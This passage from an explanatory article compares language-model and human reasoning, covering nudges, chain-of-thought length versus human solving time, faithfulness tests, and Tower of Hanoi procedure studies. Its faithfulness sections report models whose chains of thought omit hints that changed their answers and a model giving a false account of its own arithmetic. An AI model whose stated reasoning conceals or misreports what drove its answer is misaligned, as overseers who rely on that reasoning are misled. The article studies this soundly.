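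Counting can't explain everything that Lewis and Mitchell found, however. They also used grids of digits with one entry missing, and moved the gap from its usual place in the bottom right corner. This made no difference to people but sharply reduced the models' scores. Replacing the digits with symbols lowered neither people's scores nor the models'. In a task with stories, the order of the possible answers affected the models but not people. These models were all released by 2023 and had to answer without a chain of thought, so the results may not hold for current models. They do show that changes people hardly notice could cause the older models to make mistakes, and Studdiford and Lupyan's critics would need to find this kind of difference in current ones.

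### When a model becomes more accurate than people

In several of these comparisons, models were most like people at a middling level of ability and became less like them as they improved further. GPT-4 stopped making the usual mistake on the bat-and-ball problem, and DeepSeek-R1 avoided everyday mistakes that a 12-billion-weight model shared with people. This is partly because a difference in accuracy limits how often a model and a person can give the same answer. If a person gets 71% of two-choice problems right and a model gets 90%, they can't agree on more than 81% of them, even if the model fails only where the person does. Once a model is more accurate than people, further improvement therefore lowers its highest possible agreement with them, whether or not its method changes.

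The few mistakes that stronger models make can still be quite like people's. LeGris and colleagues used classifiers to distinguish people's errors from those of models. The classifiers did best on GPT-OSS-120B at low and medium effort, when the model was less accurate than people, and were right 68% to 77% of the time. For the two set-ups that outperformed people, they were right 57% to 63% of the time, which was not reliably better than guessing. Weaker models may produce more answers that follow no recognisable rule, whereas a stronger model, like a person, tends to go wrong by choosing a plausible rule that doesn't quite fit.

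Stronger models also came closer to people in how easily others could influence their choices. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026) used a game in which players choose between baskets of hidden prizes and pay to look at each prize before choosing. A nudge is a way of presenting options that steers people without forbidding anything, such as offering one basket as a default. People chose that basket 51% of the time without the offer and 88% of the time with it. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, both from 2024, accepted the default every time. The default was usually a decent choice, so they may not have lost much by accepting it.

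Random suggestions are a better test because there is no general reason to follow them. People chose a basket suggested at the start 35% of the time, and eight of the 14 models did so significantly more often. The strongest reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from 2025, didn't differ significantly from people, but they may not be equally hard to sway, since the test could have missed a small difference. When the game highlighted an unhelpful row of prizes, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro looked there first 86% of the time, compared with 57% for people. Some models earned about as many points as people but searched for information very differently.

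Even for one model, the resemblance to people depended on how long it reasoned, and longer reasoning cost more. GPT-5 accepted the default 99% of the time with minimal effort, which was more often than people did, but less often than people with medium effort. At some level of effort between those settings, it would have matched the human rate, but only because its rate fell from above the human rate to below it as effort increased.

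## Does the chain of thought show how the model reaches its answer?

A chain of thought looks like a record of how a model worked something out, with plans, partial results and interjections such as "wait". If the record were accurate, we could read it to see whether the model reasons as people do. Researchers have compared its length with how long people take, and have changed its words to see whether the answer changes too.

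### How much models write and how long people take

People take longer over harder problems, while a calculator takes about as long over an easy sum as a hard one. To test whether reasoning models resemble people in this respect, de Varda, Fedorenko and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, gave both seven kinds of problem, including arithmetic, syllogisms and the coloured-grid puzzles of ARC. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, the researchers timed people to the millisecond but counted tokens for the models, because a model's running time depends more on its hardware than on the problem.

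The main results in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) came from DeepSeek-R1. Within each kind of problem, the model tended to write longer chains on the problems that took people longer. The correlation averaged 0.57, so chain length accounts for roughly a third of the variation in people's times. When the researchers compared the average chain length for each kind of problem with people's average time, the correlation was 0.97.

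The second figure is much higher, but it rests on only seven points, one for each kind of problem. Each point is an average, and timing thousands of answers makes the averages more precise but doesn't add more points. Arithmetic took people and models the least effort and the grid puzzles took the most. A few extremes like these can produce a high correlation even if people and models agree only roughly on the order of the tasks in between. If the seven kinds were a random sample of reasoning problems, the usual formula would put the correlation for all such problems between about 0.80 and nearly 1. Hu and Wang left out the grid puzzles when they tested two other models. The correlation across the remaining six tasks was about 0.89, and the same formula gives a range of 0.28 to 0.99.

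Some of the time people spend on the grid puzzles goes on editing the grid rather than thinking. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Wang (2026; a different Wang from Hu's co-author) reanalysed the data and found that, among failed human attempts, the fastest quarter involved a median of 16 changes to the grid and the slowest quarter 79.

### The dispute over the match

The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published the study, also published three letters criticizing it. In one, *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) changed the length of the chain directly. They ran GPT-OSS-120B on six of the study's tasks at different effort settings, including one with no chain, and its accuracy hardly changed on five of the tasks. The model also wrote about as much when adding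 one-digit numbers as two-digit ones, although people took longer over the two-digit sums. Vankov and colleagues suggest that training data pairs harder problems with longer worked solutions, so a model could learn to write more on certain problems without needing the extra text to solve them.

A weakness of the accuracy result is that reasoning models already get nearly all of these arithmetic problems right, so a longer chain can hardly improve accuracy. But if the model does as well with no chain, it didn't need one on those tasks, and the chain's length doesn't measure work the answer depended on.

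Yueqing Hu's letter questioned whether a chain of thought describes the computation that produces the words after it. The chain may instead be scaffolding that steers those words. Marin Dujmović objected to inferring a shared mechanism from similar behaviour. In Dujmović's example, a bird and a car both take longer to cover longer distances, but they move by different mechanisms.

According to Hu and Wang, de Varda and colleagues replied that the match is a fact that needs explaining. They placed it at the "rational" level, which concerns how much effort a problem calls for, and did not claim that people and models take the same steps. They also told Hu that a chain can reflect how much thinking a problem takes without accurately describing that thinking. De Varda had made a similar point to MIT News, saying that chains often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is right and that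 the actual computation probably isn't linguistic. Nobody in the exchange treats chain length as proof that models reason by the same mechanism as people. They still disagree about whether a model writes more because the problem requires it or because similar problems had longer solutions in its training data.

Hu and Wang have since tried to settle this by testing two sizes of GPT-OSS on six tasks at low, medium and high effort. The match with people's times was practically the same at every setting. They had said beforehand that this result would be uninformative if the settings didn't change the length of the chains. The settings hardly changed it on arithmetic and changed it only modestly on the other tasks, so by the researchers' own standard the stable match tells us little. They conclude that the effort setting limits how much the model may write, and that training has already fixed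 how the model divides its effort among problems.

Their comparison of harder and easier arithmetic is more useful. They compared subtraction with addition, three numbers with two, two-digit numbers with one-digit numbers, and sums that need a carry with sums that don't. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the models wrote more on the harder version. The 48 are closer to 16 independent comparisons, because the three effort settings produced nearly the same chains. The exception was a comparison of one-digit and two-digit problems, where Vankov and colleagues had also found little difference.

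Carries slowed people down when the problem was in digits, but not reliably when it was in words, and the length of the larger model's chains followed the same pattern. The length of the question can't explain the model's carry effect, since 36 + 53 and 36 + 59 are equally long and only the second needs a carry. But a written solution to the second would be slightly longer because it has to mention the carry, and a model that had learned the usual length of such solutions would show the effect too. The explanation that Vankov and colleagues proposed has therefore not been ruled out.

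That explanation seems incomplete, because it implies that a model trained to copy long solutions to hard problems should match people's times well. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, tested six smaller models that had been trained to reproduce chains written by DeepSeek-R1, which had itself learned by trial and reward. R1's chain lengths had an average correlation of 0.64 with people's times, but those of its imitators only 0.34. The ordinary models from which the imitators were made had scored 0.53, so the training weakened the match with people's times, even though it raised the average share of problems solved from 86% to 90%.

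Copying long solutions is evidently not enough to produce the match. Hu and colleagues conclude that the match comes from reinforcement learning, but their results for ordinary models don't fit this conclusion well. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, scored 0.56. They also say the imitators lengthen the original models' text by a constant factor of about 2.44. Multiplying every length by the same number would not change the correlation, so the imitators must also have distributed their text differently among the problems.

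A model might also write more on harder syllogisms because of their wording, since those with "some" and "not" are often harder than those with "all". *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) used problems without such verbal cues. Abductive reasoning means looking for the best explanation of some facts. For example, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and the performers later have to make something seem like part of the act. Either Alec jumped up in front of everyone or his phone rang during a performance, and the phone ringing is the better explanation.

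Arthur gave 160 such items to 120 people and seven reasoning models. After he controlled for item length, which strongly affected people's times, the correlations between chain length and human time ranged from 0.23 to 0.55. The correlation for DeepSeek-V3 was 0.20, not significantly lower than R1's 0.33. The match therefore extends to problems with no telltale form, but here too it is not clear that the reasoning models' special training produces it. Arthur also found that more effort made models more accurate on the hardest third of the problems, which supports the suspicion that many of the tasks in the earlier dispute were too easy to show any benefit.

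People and models tended to fail on the same items. People scored 82.5% on the items R1 got right and 47.8% on those it got wrong. Arthur takes this as a sign that the models were reasoning about the problems and had not memorised the answers. However, people would score 50% by guessing, so some of the items R1 got wrong may be ambiguous or have the less plausible explanation marked as correct.

### Long failures and short ones

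A correlation across problems shows which ones take longest, but not what people and models do when they have trouble with one. Wang compared successful and failed attempts at the same grid puzzle. People's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones. For models, the failed attempts had the longer chains, about twice as long as the successful ones before adjusting for difficulty.

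One interpretation is that many people give up early on a puzzle they don't expect to solve, while a model keeps writing. People also stop for reasons that have little to do with reasoning, such as boredom. Each model attempted each puzzle only once, so Wang could compare different models on the same puzzle, but not one model's successful and failed attempts at it. The contrast appeared again on intuitive problems. On relational problems, such as working out an order from a few comparisons, it depended on how Wang analysed the data, and each model made only five to eight mistakes.

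The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* reports another irregularity. Most of the ten reasoning models in one set of tests wrote more on harder versions of a task. But when a question combined two problems, the amount each model wrote didn't match the total it wrote when given the problems separately. People might well fail this test too, because they get tired or because the first problem prepares them for the second. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on worked derivations and described the link between length and difficulty as "brittle".

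### Changing the words

The length of a chain of thought could track a problem's difficulty even if the words meant nothing. Researchers test whether the words matter by changing them. Quanta Magazine reports that Kambhampati's group replaced the correct working in a small model's training examples with incorrect or irrelevant working, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. When the group trained a model only on correct working, the model sometimes wrote invalid working followed by a correct answer. In these models, correct answers can't have depended on sound working.

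Worked examples in a prompt seem to matter somewhat more. According to the literature review in *Confidence-aware pseudo-label selection and verifier training for semi-supervised LLM reasoning* (2026), examples with invalid steps still provide much of the benefit of valid ones, though the relevance and order of the steps can matter. Irrelevant or inaccurate examples can also do harm.

In 2024, researchers at New York University replaced the words in the chain of thought with rows of dots, and small models did well on some tasks. A dot carries no information, but the model still performs a full pass through its layers at each one, and later passes can use the results. This extra computation should help most when a problem splits into many small checks that don't depend on each other, such as looking for two numbers in a list that add up to 100.

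Dots should help much less when each step needs the result of the one before. Within a pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so the number of layers limits how many steps can follow one another. In the earlier problem about cartons of eggs, writing "72" instead of a dot gets around this limit because the next pass can use that result from its first layer.

Researchers have also deleted or altered steps in chains written by existing models. In 2025, a group from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, studied leading open models on benchmark mathematics questions and found that between 30% and 60% of the steps had minimal effect on the answer. Quanta Magazine reported that removing half of the steps barely reduces performance.

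A step can be a real part of the reasoning even if deleting it doesn't change the answer. Suppose the chain for the egg problem works out 72, subtracts 9 to get 63, and then confirms that 63 + 9 is 72. Deleting the last step changes nothing, because the subtraction was right. In a person's notes we would call that step a check. It would affect the answer only if there were an earlier mistake, so a test that deletes steps from mostly correct chains will seldom show that checks are useful.

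### The same test on recent commercial models

Most of these results come from small or open models, and the researchers interviewed by Quanta Magazine acknowledged that such findings may not apply to the leading products. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested 16 models from several companies, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They had each model answer step by step, removed one sentence at a time, and checked whether the answer changed. Removing a step changed Claude's answer less than 2% of the time on 486 medical questions, and GPT-5.4's answer 0.1% of the time when the task was to judge whether a film review was positive.

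Many of the deleted sentences repeated something in the question. If the question mentions that a patient has a raised count of a certain white blood cell, Claude can still read this after the step about it is deleted. A doctor with eleven reasons for a diagnosis wouldn't usually abandon it either if one were crossed out. The steps mattered more when the evidence conflicted. Removing a step changed Claude's answer 35% of the time on invented reviews that praised one thing and condemned another, such as a beautiful story but terrible acting, compared with 3% on reviews with a single clue.

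Basu and Chakraborty also asked DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary. The model then wrote about 18 steps on average instead of 12, but deleting a step changed the answer only slightly more often (15.4% of the time instead of 14.1%).

Their highest scores are hard to believe. They report that removing one sentence changed o4-mini's verdict on film reviews 88% of the time, and that a single sentence alone recovered the verdict less than 2% of the time. Guessing between the two possible verdicts would recover it about half the time. A rate this far below chance suggests that the marking program often found no answer it could read. If it counted a missing answer as a changed one, the steps would seem more necessary than they were. This error would have raised the scores for Claude and GPT-5.4, so it can't explain why they are low.

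Basu and Chakraborty think that steps matter in models trained by reinforcement learning but mostly don't in others. They cite o4-mini and two versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 32 and 70 billion weights. But Hu and colleagues list the R1 versions of those sizes among models that learned by copying R1's chains. Basu and Chakraborty also mention evidence against their view from Han and colleagues, who found in 2026 that training that rewarded only correct answers left accuracy unchanged but reduced faithfulness (the degree to which a chain reflects the process behind the answer) by 10 to 14 points.

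The interpretability company Goodfire trained probes, small programs that try to read the final answer from a model's internal state while the model is still writing its chain of thought. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* describes cases in which the model continued its chain after the probes could read the answer. How often this happened depended on the difficulty of the task. Stopping the chain early saved up to 68% of the tokens with minimal loss of accuracy. Where the savings were that large, most of the chain came after the model had in effect reached its answer.

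### What a chain leaves out

A chain of thought can mislead without containing anything false if it omits what decided the answer. To test for this, researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the chain mentions it. Basu and Chakraborty cite a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which, when reasoning models used a hint, their chains mentioned it only 1% to 20% of the time.

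A 2026 evaluation by Young, which they also cite, gives much higher figures. It tested 12 open models with 7 billion to 685 billion weights, and their faithfulness scores ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. A model's training method predicted its score better than its size did. Scores from different faithfulness tests aren't directly comparable, but the range within this one evaluation is too wide to safely say that chains of thought in general are faithful or unfaithful.

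A chain that leaves something out in this way can still affect the answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) conclude that the chain influences a model's answer but that models fail to acknowledge the influence. The chain can therefore help cause an answer and still explain it poorly. Claude's false account of how it added 36 and 59 was a simpler case, because Claude wrote it only after answering.

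A reward that depends only on the final answer does little to make a model mention a hint. Pavel Izmailov, who worked on Anthropic's first reasoning models, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts whether reinforcement learning encourages faithful chains of thought at all.

### When a model needs the written steps

Chains of thought can still be useful, because some problems take more steps than a model can fit into one pass. In school mathematics, where each number is used to calculate the next, the two models in Basu and Chakraborty's study that imitate DeepSeek-R1 changed their answers more than 90% of the time when a step was missing. The doubts about unreadable answers apply to this figure too, though one would expect it to be high.

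Models often write "hmm", "aha!" or "but wait" in their chains of thought, as people do on scratch paper. TechTalks' *Why we misinterpret LLM ‘reasoning’* (2025) quotes researchers who warn that this resemblance is weak evidence that models use the words for the same purpose. But when Wang compared chains on the grid puzzles, controlling for length, puzzle and model, the failed ones contained more expressions such as "wait" and "actually". On relational problems, the failed chains repeated themselves more. A reader could use these signs to judge whether the model is likely to be wrong, even without knowing what the words do inside the model.

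Bubeck goes much further, claiming that OpenAI's model solved a geometry problem by reasoning as a human would. A model can hardly produce a research proof in a single pass, so it must have needed written steps. But those steps may not show what led the model to try one idea and not another. Outsiders can't easily investigate this, because OpenAI has not published the raw chains of its reasoning models since 2024, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic also keep theirs private. When someone like Basu or Chakraborty deletes a step from a commercial model's answer, the model generally wrote that step for the user to read.

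Evidence for Bubeck's claim could also come from the model's internal states instead of its chain of thought. In *Human-like learning in reasoning models*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues used brain scans of people learning to play unfamiliar games. The internal states of a leading reasoning model predicted activity in the relevant brain regions about ten times better than two other kinds of game-playing program did. The model's behaviour was also the closest to that of people while they were discovering how a game worked. Dujmović's objection still applies, since states can be correlated even when the processes differ, but this is a closer comparison than comparing seconds with tokens.

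### People's accounts of their own reasoning

People also leave out what influenced them. In a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier, participants had to tie together two cords hanging from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. One solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and nudged a cord, as if by accident. Many then found the solution within a minute. When asked how they had thought of it, they tended to say it had just come to them. Fewer than a third mentioned the moving cord, even after persistent questioning.

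Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson discussed this experiment and several of their own in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one, they asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People strongly favoured the pair on the far right. Nobody gave its position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether position could have had an effect, nearly everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices by working out what would plausibly lead someone to make them. Claude's account of how it does addition fits this description.

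People will even explain choices they didn't make. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed participants pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the switches. When they missed one, they usually gave reasons, and some mentioned features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. The researchers called this choice blindness.

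The one-third of Maier's participants who mentioned the cord can't be compared directly with the 1% to 20% of cases in which models revealed a hint. Maier questioned people persistently after they had finished, whereas researchers who give models hints usually just check whether the chain of thought mentions them. A written hint is also part of the text that a model processes, so the model could easily repeat it, while a person may never consciously notice a cord moving at the edge of their vision.

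The timing of the report matters too. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), the psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people who think aloud during a task give fairly dependable reports if they only say what is passing through their minds and don't try to explain it. A model writes its chain before its answer, so the chain is more like thinking aloud than like the shoppers' explanations. If that comparison is right, a model omitting a hint from its chain is a more serious failing than a person giving a false reason afterwards.

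Unfaithful explanations alone don't distinguish models from people. If omitting a hint proved that a model doesn't reason, it would prove the same of Maier's participants, who did solve the problem. But this similarity doesn't support Bubeck's argument either. If people can be wrong about how they reached a conclusion, a chain of thought that reads like a person's account is weak evidence that the model reached its conclusion as a person would.

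The experiments with dots and irrelevant working suggest a clearer difference between people and models. A person who multiplies on paper reads the digits back, and would be stuck if someone replaced them with dots. A row of dots can still help a model, because it adds room for calculation that doesn't appear in the text. Researchers have shown this only in small models and on some tasks. They would need to edit the raw chains of the leading commercial models to find out how far it is true of them, but the companies keep those chains private.

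## Do models keep to a procedure when a problem grows or changes?

Researchers can test whether a model follows a procedure by making a problem longer or changing its details and seeing where the answers start to go wrong. This test doesn't rely on the model's chain of thought. Someone who knows long division can use the same steps to divide a longer number, though with more chances to make a mistake, and it doesn't matter whether the number stands for apples or euros.

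### The Tower of Hanoi

The best-known test of this kind uses a nineteenth-century puzzle. Discs of different sizes sit on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

Before the largest disc can move, all the others must be on the middle peg. Afterwards they have to move again, on top of it. If *M*(*n*) is the smallest number of moves for *n* discs, then

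*M*(*n*) = 2*M*(*n* − 1) + 1.

A puzzle with *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three discs take 7, ten take 1,023 and twenty take 1,048,575.

Each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves, but the moves don't get harder to choose. With an even number of discs, the solver can use odd-numbered moves to shift the smallest disc one peg to the right, or from the third peg back to the first. On even-numbered moves, the solver makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disc where it is. A child could follow this rule, but might well lose track during the 1,023 moves that ten discs require.

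### Apple's puzzle study

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple used this puzzle and three others to test reasoning models in *The Illusion of Thinking*. In checker jumping, two rows of pieces swap places. In river crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The fourth puzzle involves rearranging stacks of blocks. The researchers chose puzzles because they could change a puzzle's size without changing its rules, and because models may have seen the questions in standard mathematics tests during training.

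They compared two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking and DeepSeek-R1, with versions that answer without a long chain of thought. Each model attempted each size up to 25 times and could write up to 64,000 tokens, but could not run code. A simulator replayed the moves, and an attempt failed if it contained one illegal move.

On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and wrote much less. The reasoning models often found the right solution early, then explored wrong ones. They did better than the ordinary models on medium-sized puzzles, but both kinds failed every time on large ones. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight discs.

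The reasoning models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, until the puzzles neared the size at which accuracy collapsed. The chains then began to get shorter, although most were well below the token limit. The drop in length was largest for OpenAI's o3-mini and smaller for Claude.

The researchers then put the solution method in the prompt. They expected this to help, since carrying out a method should take less work than discovering one, but the models failed at about the same puzzle sizes as before. This is the study's strongest evidence that the models can't keep to a procedure. It is more convincing for the Tower of Hanoi than for checker jumping, where the method in the prompt was a search by trial and error. A model that followed that method would have had to explore and abandon many dead ends, which can take far more work than listing the right moves.

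The number of moves a puzzle required did not alone determine whether the models could solve it. Claude was nearly perfect on the five-disc tower, which takes 31 moves, but failed at river crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that river crossings of that size or larger are rare on the web, so the models had seen few in training. This would fit approximate retrieval, but river crossing also requires planning ahead, while following the alternating rule for the tower does not.

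### How errors compound

If a solver gets each move right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and can't correct a mistake, the chance of getting *n* moves right is *p*ⁿ. An accuracy of 99.9% per move gives only a 36% chance of completing the ten-disc tower.

| Discs | Moves | 99% right per move | 99.9% right per move | 99.99% right per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
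| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0% | 2% | 66% |

Each extra disc doubles the number of moves and adds one, which roughly squares the chance of success. A model that succeeds 90% of the time at one size should succeed about 81% of the time at the next, then 66%, 43%, 18% and 3%. On a graph of success against the number of discs, this looks like a sudden collapse, even though the model is no worse at any single move.

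The formula accounts for some of Apple's results. DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disc tower 18.2% of the time but never solved the nine-disc tower. If its slips were independent, we would expect it to solve the nine-disc tower about 3% of the time, which is less than one success on average in 25 attempts. So the failure at nine discs doesn't show that the model lost a method it had been using at eight.

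Other results don't fit a constant slip rate. Claude sometimes listed more than 100 correct moves for ten discs, but made its first mistake before the 50th move for twelve. The shortest solution for twelve discs begins with the same 1,023 moves that solve ten, because the ten smallest discs have to reach the third peg first. A solver that keeps to the procedure should do equally well on the opening moves of both puzzles. A constant slip rate also can't explain Claude's near-perfect score with five discs. If half its attempts at twelve discs had gone wrong by move 50, it would be getting about 98.6% of moves right, and would complete the 31 moves for five discs only 65% of the time.

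Random token selection wasn't the main cause either. When Shojaee and colleagues made DeepSeek-R1 always pick its most probable token, it collapsed at eight discs instead of nine.

Slips may also depend on one another. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested three reasoning models from 2025 on eight repetitive tasks, including the Tower of Hanoi, and found that the formula for independent slips fitted badly. They propose that a model pays slightly too much attention to irrelevant tokens at each step. These small errors do no harm while they are small, because the model still picks the right token, but they build up along the text until a wrong token wins. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate *r* and the number of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong. With two such directions, it reduces to

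accuracy = 1 − *e*^(−1/(*rc*²)),

where *c* is the length of the task. Suppose this formula and the one for independent slips both give 50% at 100 steps. At 50 steps independent slips would give 71%, while accumulating noise would give 94%. At 200 steps the figures are 25% and 16%. Noise of this kind therefore gives nearly perfect scores followed by a steep drop, without any change of method.

For the tower, Raju and Netrapalli gave the models a rule for finding which disc to move, and numbered the discs in a random order so that a memorised solution would not work. To find the disc for move 12, for example, the model writes 12 in binary as 1100. The lowest 1 is in the third place from the right, so the third-smallest disc moves. Accuracy still collapsed on long sequences, and the accuracy curve fitted their formula. They conclude that the models accumulated noise and that the models' reasoning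 had not failed. The fit supports this conclusion less strongly than they suggest, because other causes could also produce a plateau followed by a drop. Their formula also does not explain why the same opening moves go wrong sooner in a larger puzzle.

When Gemini 2.5 Pro added long numbers without a prescribed method, its accuracy varied erratically and didn't fit the curve. The fit was good once the prompt specified a digit-by-digit algorithm. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model had been using different methods for different lengths instead of keeping to one procedure.

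They also reduced multiplication errors by having Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, rewrite each number as a polynomial. For example, 7,869 becomes 7*x*³ + 8*x*² + 6*x* + 9, which labels each digit with its place. With these labels, Flash multiplied more accurately than Gemini 2.5 Pro did without them. Flash's errors without the labels seem to have come more from losing track of the digits' places than from using the wrong procedure.

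### The replies to Apple

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) blamed the models' failures on the design of the tests. Lawsen says the model Claude Opus wrote most of this reply. One objection was that long solutions exceed the models' output limit. At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for twelve discs but not thirteen. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed the towers with more than twelve discs. But the models began to fail at eight discs, which need only about 2,550 tokens, so the limit can't explain why they began to fail.

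Lawsen accepts this point but argues that models may stop because a list is getting long, even when they are not near the limit. One model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. That may explain some of the short answers, but not illegal moves. Apple's team found that the first mistake with eight discs typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255.

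Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the explanation with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves at a time and started each new request from the position the model had reached, so that no single answer was long. The model still failed at around eight discs. When two copies of the model took turns and discussed the moves, they had trouble with as few as four discs, mostly because they kept making legal moves that led back to earlier positions.

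Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that prints the solution for 15 discs. They did this very accurately, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for a firm result. The models evidently had the procedure in a form that a computer could run. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs probably appear in the training data, so a model could reproduce one without being able to carry it out. Both sides could be right, because writing down a procedure and executing it are different abilities, and a person may also be better at one than the other.

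Another objection was that the river crossing puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet Apple's team had counted every attempt at those cases as a failure. The team has since dropped them, but points out that the models mostly failed starting at three pairs, a solvable case, so its conclusion still stands for the models it tested.

This doesn't hold for every model of that year. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable river-crossing puzzles, and it reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four. The solution took up to 200 moves, but a boat that size makes the puzzle easy, because two pairs can cross together and one pair can always bring the boat back. The model also had little trouble with two or three pairs in a boat for two, although the models in Apple's study had failed with three pairs. It had most trouble with four or five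 pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work.

Critics also pointed out that people would fail at such lengths. A person who makes an average of one mistake per thousand moves would fail the ten-disc puzzle, which takes 1,023 moves, nearly two times in three. But a person with a real tower can see which disc is on top, and will probably notice and undo a mistake. The models had to list every move without any discs to look at. An equal test would have a person dictate all the moves from memory or with only a notepad. Apple's study didn't test any people, so it can't show that models do worse than people.

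OpenAI's Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the Apple results were due to a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 on don't have the problem. He gave no figures, and said it would be interesting to revisit the results. Apple did not make its researchers available to the magazine.

A retest from April 2026 comes close to checking this, but the newest models it covered, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro, came before GPT-5.5. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) gave six models nine kinds of puzzle, including the tower, Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. They report that accuracy was high on small puzzles and often fell by more than 50% beyond a certain size. Longer chains of thought didn't reliably help, and a gain on one kind of puzzle didn't carry over to others.

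They expected a model that really follows an algorithm to get worse gradually, and one that matches patterns to collapse abruptly. But they also note that independent slips, by the formula they give, lead to a sharp collapse on the Tower of Hanoi, so an abrupt drop there can't show which kind of model it is. A rerun on GPT-5.5 or a later model would be more useful if it recorded where the first mistake occurs and compared the opening moves for ten and twelve discs.

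### Models that see their own mistakes

In both the Apple study and the retest, the models had to plan as well as execute. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) removed the planning in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that matched common five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

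Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, so they could do the task. But without a chain of thought, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the smaller open models, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by the 15th turn. Accuracy on individual turns also fell, so the failures were not just errors accumulating at a constant rate.

To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns. When they filled it with correct answers, large models were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more mistakes they put into it, the more mistakes the same models made. The researchers call this self-conditioning, and making the models larger did not reduce it. A model trained to continue text in the most likely way may continue a text full of errors with another error.

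Sinha and colleagues point out that people usually get better at a repetitive task with practice. However, a bookkeeper who copies a wrong subtotal does carry the mistake forward, though they can still add the next entry correctly. Self-conditioning differs from this carried-over mistake because the researchers scored whether each *update* was correct, even if the total before it was wrong.

The effect disappeared in the reasoning models the researchers tested, all versions of Qwen3. Those models didn't refer back to their earlier answers, perhaps because the software removed earlier chains of thought from the record, or because their training had rewarded success instead of likely continuations. The effect also shrank in ordinary models when the researchers removed the history from the input.

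Models also managed much longer runs with a chain of thought. One test measured the largest number of words a model could add up in one go with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 managed only a handful without a chain, while DeepSeek-R1 reached over 100, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If GPT-5's errors were independent, that would be about one mistake in 10,000 steps. But this task is more forgiving than the tower, because a sum can be split into parts and added in any order, while each move in the tower depends on the one before.

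By the same calculation, an improvement that would hardly show in an ordinary test score can let a model complete ten times as many steps. If slips are independent, a model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without a slip, and a model that gets 99.9% right has an even chance of completing about 693.

### A million moves without a mistake

In November 2025 a system built around a small language model solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, making all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used gpt-4.1-mini, which is not a reasoning model. Each call gave the model a strategy for the puzzle, the current position and the previous move, with no other record of earlier calls, and asked for only the next move and the position after it. *LEAD* (2026) describes a similar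 arrangement, which was also used for checker jumping. The reason given in both papers is that old mistakes can't build up in the text.

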